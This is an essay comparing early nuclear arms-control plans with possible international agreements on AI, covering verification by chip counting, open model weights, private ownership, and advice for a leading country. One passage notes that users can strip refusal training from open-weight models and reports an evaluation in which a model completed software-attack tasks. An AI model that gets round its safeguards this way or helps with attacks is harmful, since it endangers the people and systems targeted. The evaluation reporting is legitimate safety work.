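The consultants' idea of treating the mere existence of an unauthorised plant as a warning also transfers badly to AI. Data centres have so many ordinary uses that a treaty could hardly ban all those outside international ownership. Inspectors would have to find out what the owners were doing with the chips, which the consultants had wanted to avoid having to do with plants. A treaty could instead confine large-scale training to licensed sites, as Plan A proposes. A large unlicensed site would then be a clear warning, but as algorithms improved, a violator would need a smaller and smaller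 site.

### What inspectors would see

Zaidi and Dafoe list verification among the main differences between nuclear technology and AI. A country can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments without its rival's help, but a company can finish training a new model without any such outward sign. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker studied nuclear inspection and reached a more hopeful conclusion. He found that governments might reduce the difficulties to a level that arms control has handled before, but they would need to focus on hardware and develop the technical methods in advance.

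How much the host would have to reveal depends on what the inspectors check.

| What inspectors examine | What they could learn | What the host might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and electricity supply | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Little that outsiders cannot already observe |
| Number and type of chips | Whether the site matches its declaration | Its exact capacity, which would help a rival plan an attack |
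| Records of how the chips ran | Whether the operator probably trained a large model | The timing and scale of its research, and some of its customers' activity |
| Code, training data and the model | What the model can do and how the company made it | Its most valuable methods, and possibly the weights |

Counting chips would therefore be the easiest place to start, but it would not reveal whether a company was using permitted chips for a forbidden purpose. Hickey, whom Hatz also reviews, draws on the 1987 missile treaty to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically distinguishable. Inspectors might then confirm, without reading a site's code, that it was only serving customers.

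The trade-off between transparency and security also applies to AI, but the leading country has more to fear from inspection than the United States did in 1946, because thorough inspection could give a rival the algorithms on which the lead depends. American companies might therefore resist inspection as strongly as the Chinese government would. American defence contractors came to have similar worries about Soviet inspectors in 1987.

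### What a leader could take back

A leader in AI can withdraw access to a model, but it cannot take back weights that others have copied. Canada was in a similar position when it ended its nuclear help to India but could not recover the plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights openly also can no longer monitor users or improve the safeguards.

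Model weights lose their competitive value much faster than plutonium does. India's plutonium was as useful in a bomb in 1974 as when the reactor made it, whereas a leading model may be ordinary within a year. A leader that shared weights and then saw the deal collapse would have lost an advantage that was already shrinking. But an old model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers can still do so after better models appear. Sharing older weights therefore threatens public safety more than the leader's position.

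The 1946 plans depended on separating safe activities from dangerous ones, and denaturing failed to keep them separate. Developers of open-weight models rely on safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, but users who run the model themselves can remove those safeguards. Even with the safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop software attacks, although it usually refused openly malicious requests. Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so a developer cannot easily separate safe requests from dangerous ones by subject.

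Moonshot tried something closer to denaturing. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. This could be more useful than a refusal, because the user receives a less capable model. Its value depends on how hard it would be for a user to restore the ability. Denatured uranium had a similar weakness, because it could be made usable in weapons again. But outside researchers can test an open-weight model, whereas in 1946 the public had to take the claims about denaturing on trust.

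### Private companies and commercial value

In 1945 the American government owned the atomic plants and could offer them to an international authority. Private companies own the leading AI models today. A president who promised to share one would need the company's consent, a purchase or a new law. A company could offer access itself, but its government could forbid the deal.

There is also no single rival to bargain with. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Soviet Union had one bomb programme, which Stalin could have stopped with an order. Beijing could probably restrain its companies too, but it would have to watch dozens of them. An agreement between one American company and one Chinese company would not bind most of their competitors.

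AI is also far more valuable commercially than atomic energy was in 1945. AI companies already have paying customers, so a leader can offer benefits that other countries want now. For the same reason, the leader would lose more by sharing, as the United States would have lost by giving up its air routes in 1944.

Other countries can also turn to China for AI. Luong writes that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors, and that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. When the Americans offered atomic electricity in 1946, no other country could make a comparable offer. An American offer of AI access with strict political conditions would have to compete with Chinese models that anyone can download.

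### No Hiroshima, and no obvious limit

The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world what an atomic bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them, and that the risk of AI accidents can seem subtle or fantastic. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments were expressing concern about AI while continuing to race, according to the Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026).

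Hiroshima made governments take radical plans for international control seriously, but it also led Stalin to order a full-scale bomb programme. As long as no country has used advanced AI in a comparable attack, the country leading in AI can still raise the subject early, as Bohr wanted. It would then have to persuade its own public and its rival with tests and forecasts, which are easier to dismiss than a destroyed city.

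Zaidi and Dafoe identify another difference that may matter more. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, which helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible. By contrast, they see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each was vulnerable to the other. They think an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what stability would mean.

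Some differences favour agreement. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests were less completely opposed. They also described AI research as much more open than atomic research, though that contrast has since weakened.

### Advice for an AI leader

The atomic record offers some guidance to a leader that wants an agreement, but sharing alone could make a race worse. Stafford and colleagues found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, in a model that Hatz describes. If a leader shared its research without limiting what both sides did next, its rival would get closer and both would still have the same reasons to hurry. The following advice therefore applies to sharing as part of a deal that also restrains the leader.

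A country that leads in AI should open talks with its rival before the rival has made an expensive commitment to its own program, and before using the technology to pressure it. Every American plan for atomic control reached Stalin after he had ordered his own bomb, so there is no evidence that an earlier approach would have succeeded. China already has a large AI industry, so the time for an early approach has passed, but the American and Chinese governments could still talk before either lets AI systems run most of its AI research.

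Both sides should give up about the same amount in the opening steps, and both should be able to reverse them. Baruch's and Gromyko's timetables each put most of the early risk on the other side, whereas the inspections of 1987 were mutual. In AI, each government might begin by letting the other count the chips at a few declared data centres. But the same step can affect the two sides differently. A pause in training would preserve the leader's advantage if the laggard had to stop as well, but would reduce it if the laggard could use the time to copy published work. The two sides would have to agree on who was ahead, and current measures leave much open to dispute.

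A government should also secure legal approval at home for whatever it promises. The McMahon Act blocked the cooperation that Roosevelt and Truman had promised Britain without consulting Congress. But the Senate can withhold its approval, as it has with the Law of the Sea convention, and an AI lead could end before the Senate votes on a treaty to share it. The leading country could reduce this problem by delivering something useful at once, such as chips on the recipient's territory, so that less depends on a future vote. However, whatever it delivered would be harder to take back if the recipient broke the deal.

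If the leader wants others to rely on a shared system, it has to give them real influence over it. INTELSAT's members initially accepted American control because they could expect it to shrink. The Soviet Union had no such prospect in the Atomic Development Authority, where it expected to lose almost every vote. For AI, members would need influence over what to train, when to release it and who may use it. INTELSAT is weak evidence of what rivals would accept, though, because the Soviet Union never joined and the stakes were low. A government that thinks its survival depends on AI might not accept being outvoted even occasionally. Votes would also give members little influence if one of them controlled all the chips.

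Finally, the offer has to be worth more to the rival than its own programme. Sweden gave up plans to make its own plutonium partly because reactors running on American fuel were cheaper, whereas European governments built their own rocket because American launches came with conditions. Access to a leading model may be very attractive to a country with no AI industry, but it is worth much less to China, which can expect to build a similar model within months. Extra chips would be worth more to China, but they would also strengthen the programme that the leader wants to restrain.

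Sweden could separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons, but a government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others cannot separate the benefits of AI from its security in the same way. It would have little reason to accept income or access in place of its own programme unless the leading country also agreed to verifiable limits on what it built.
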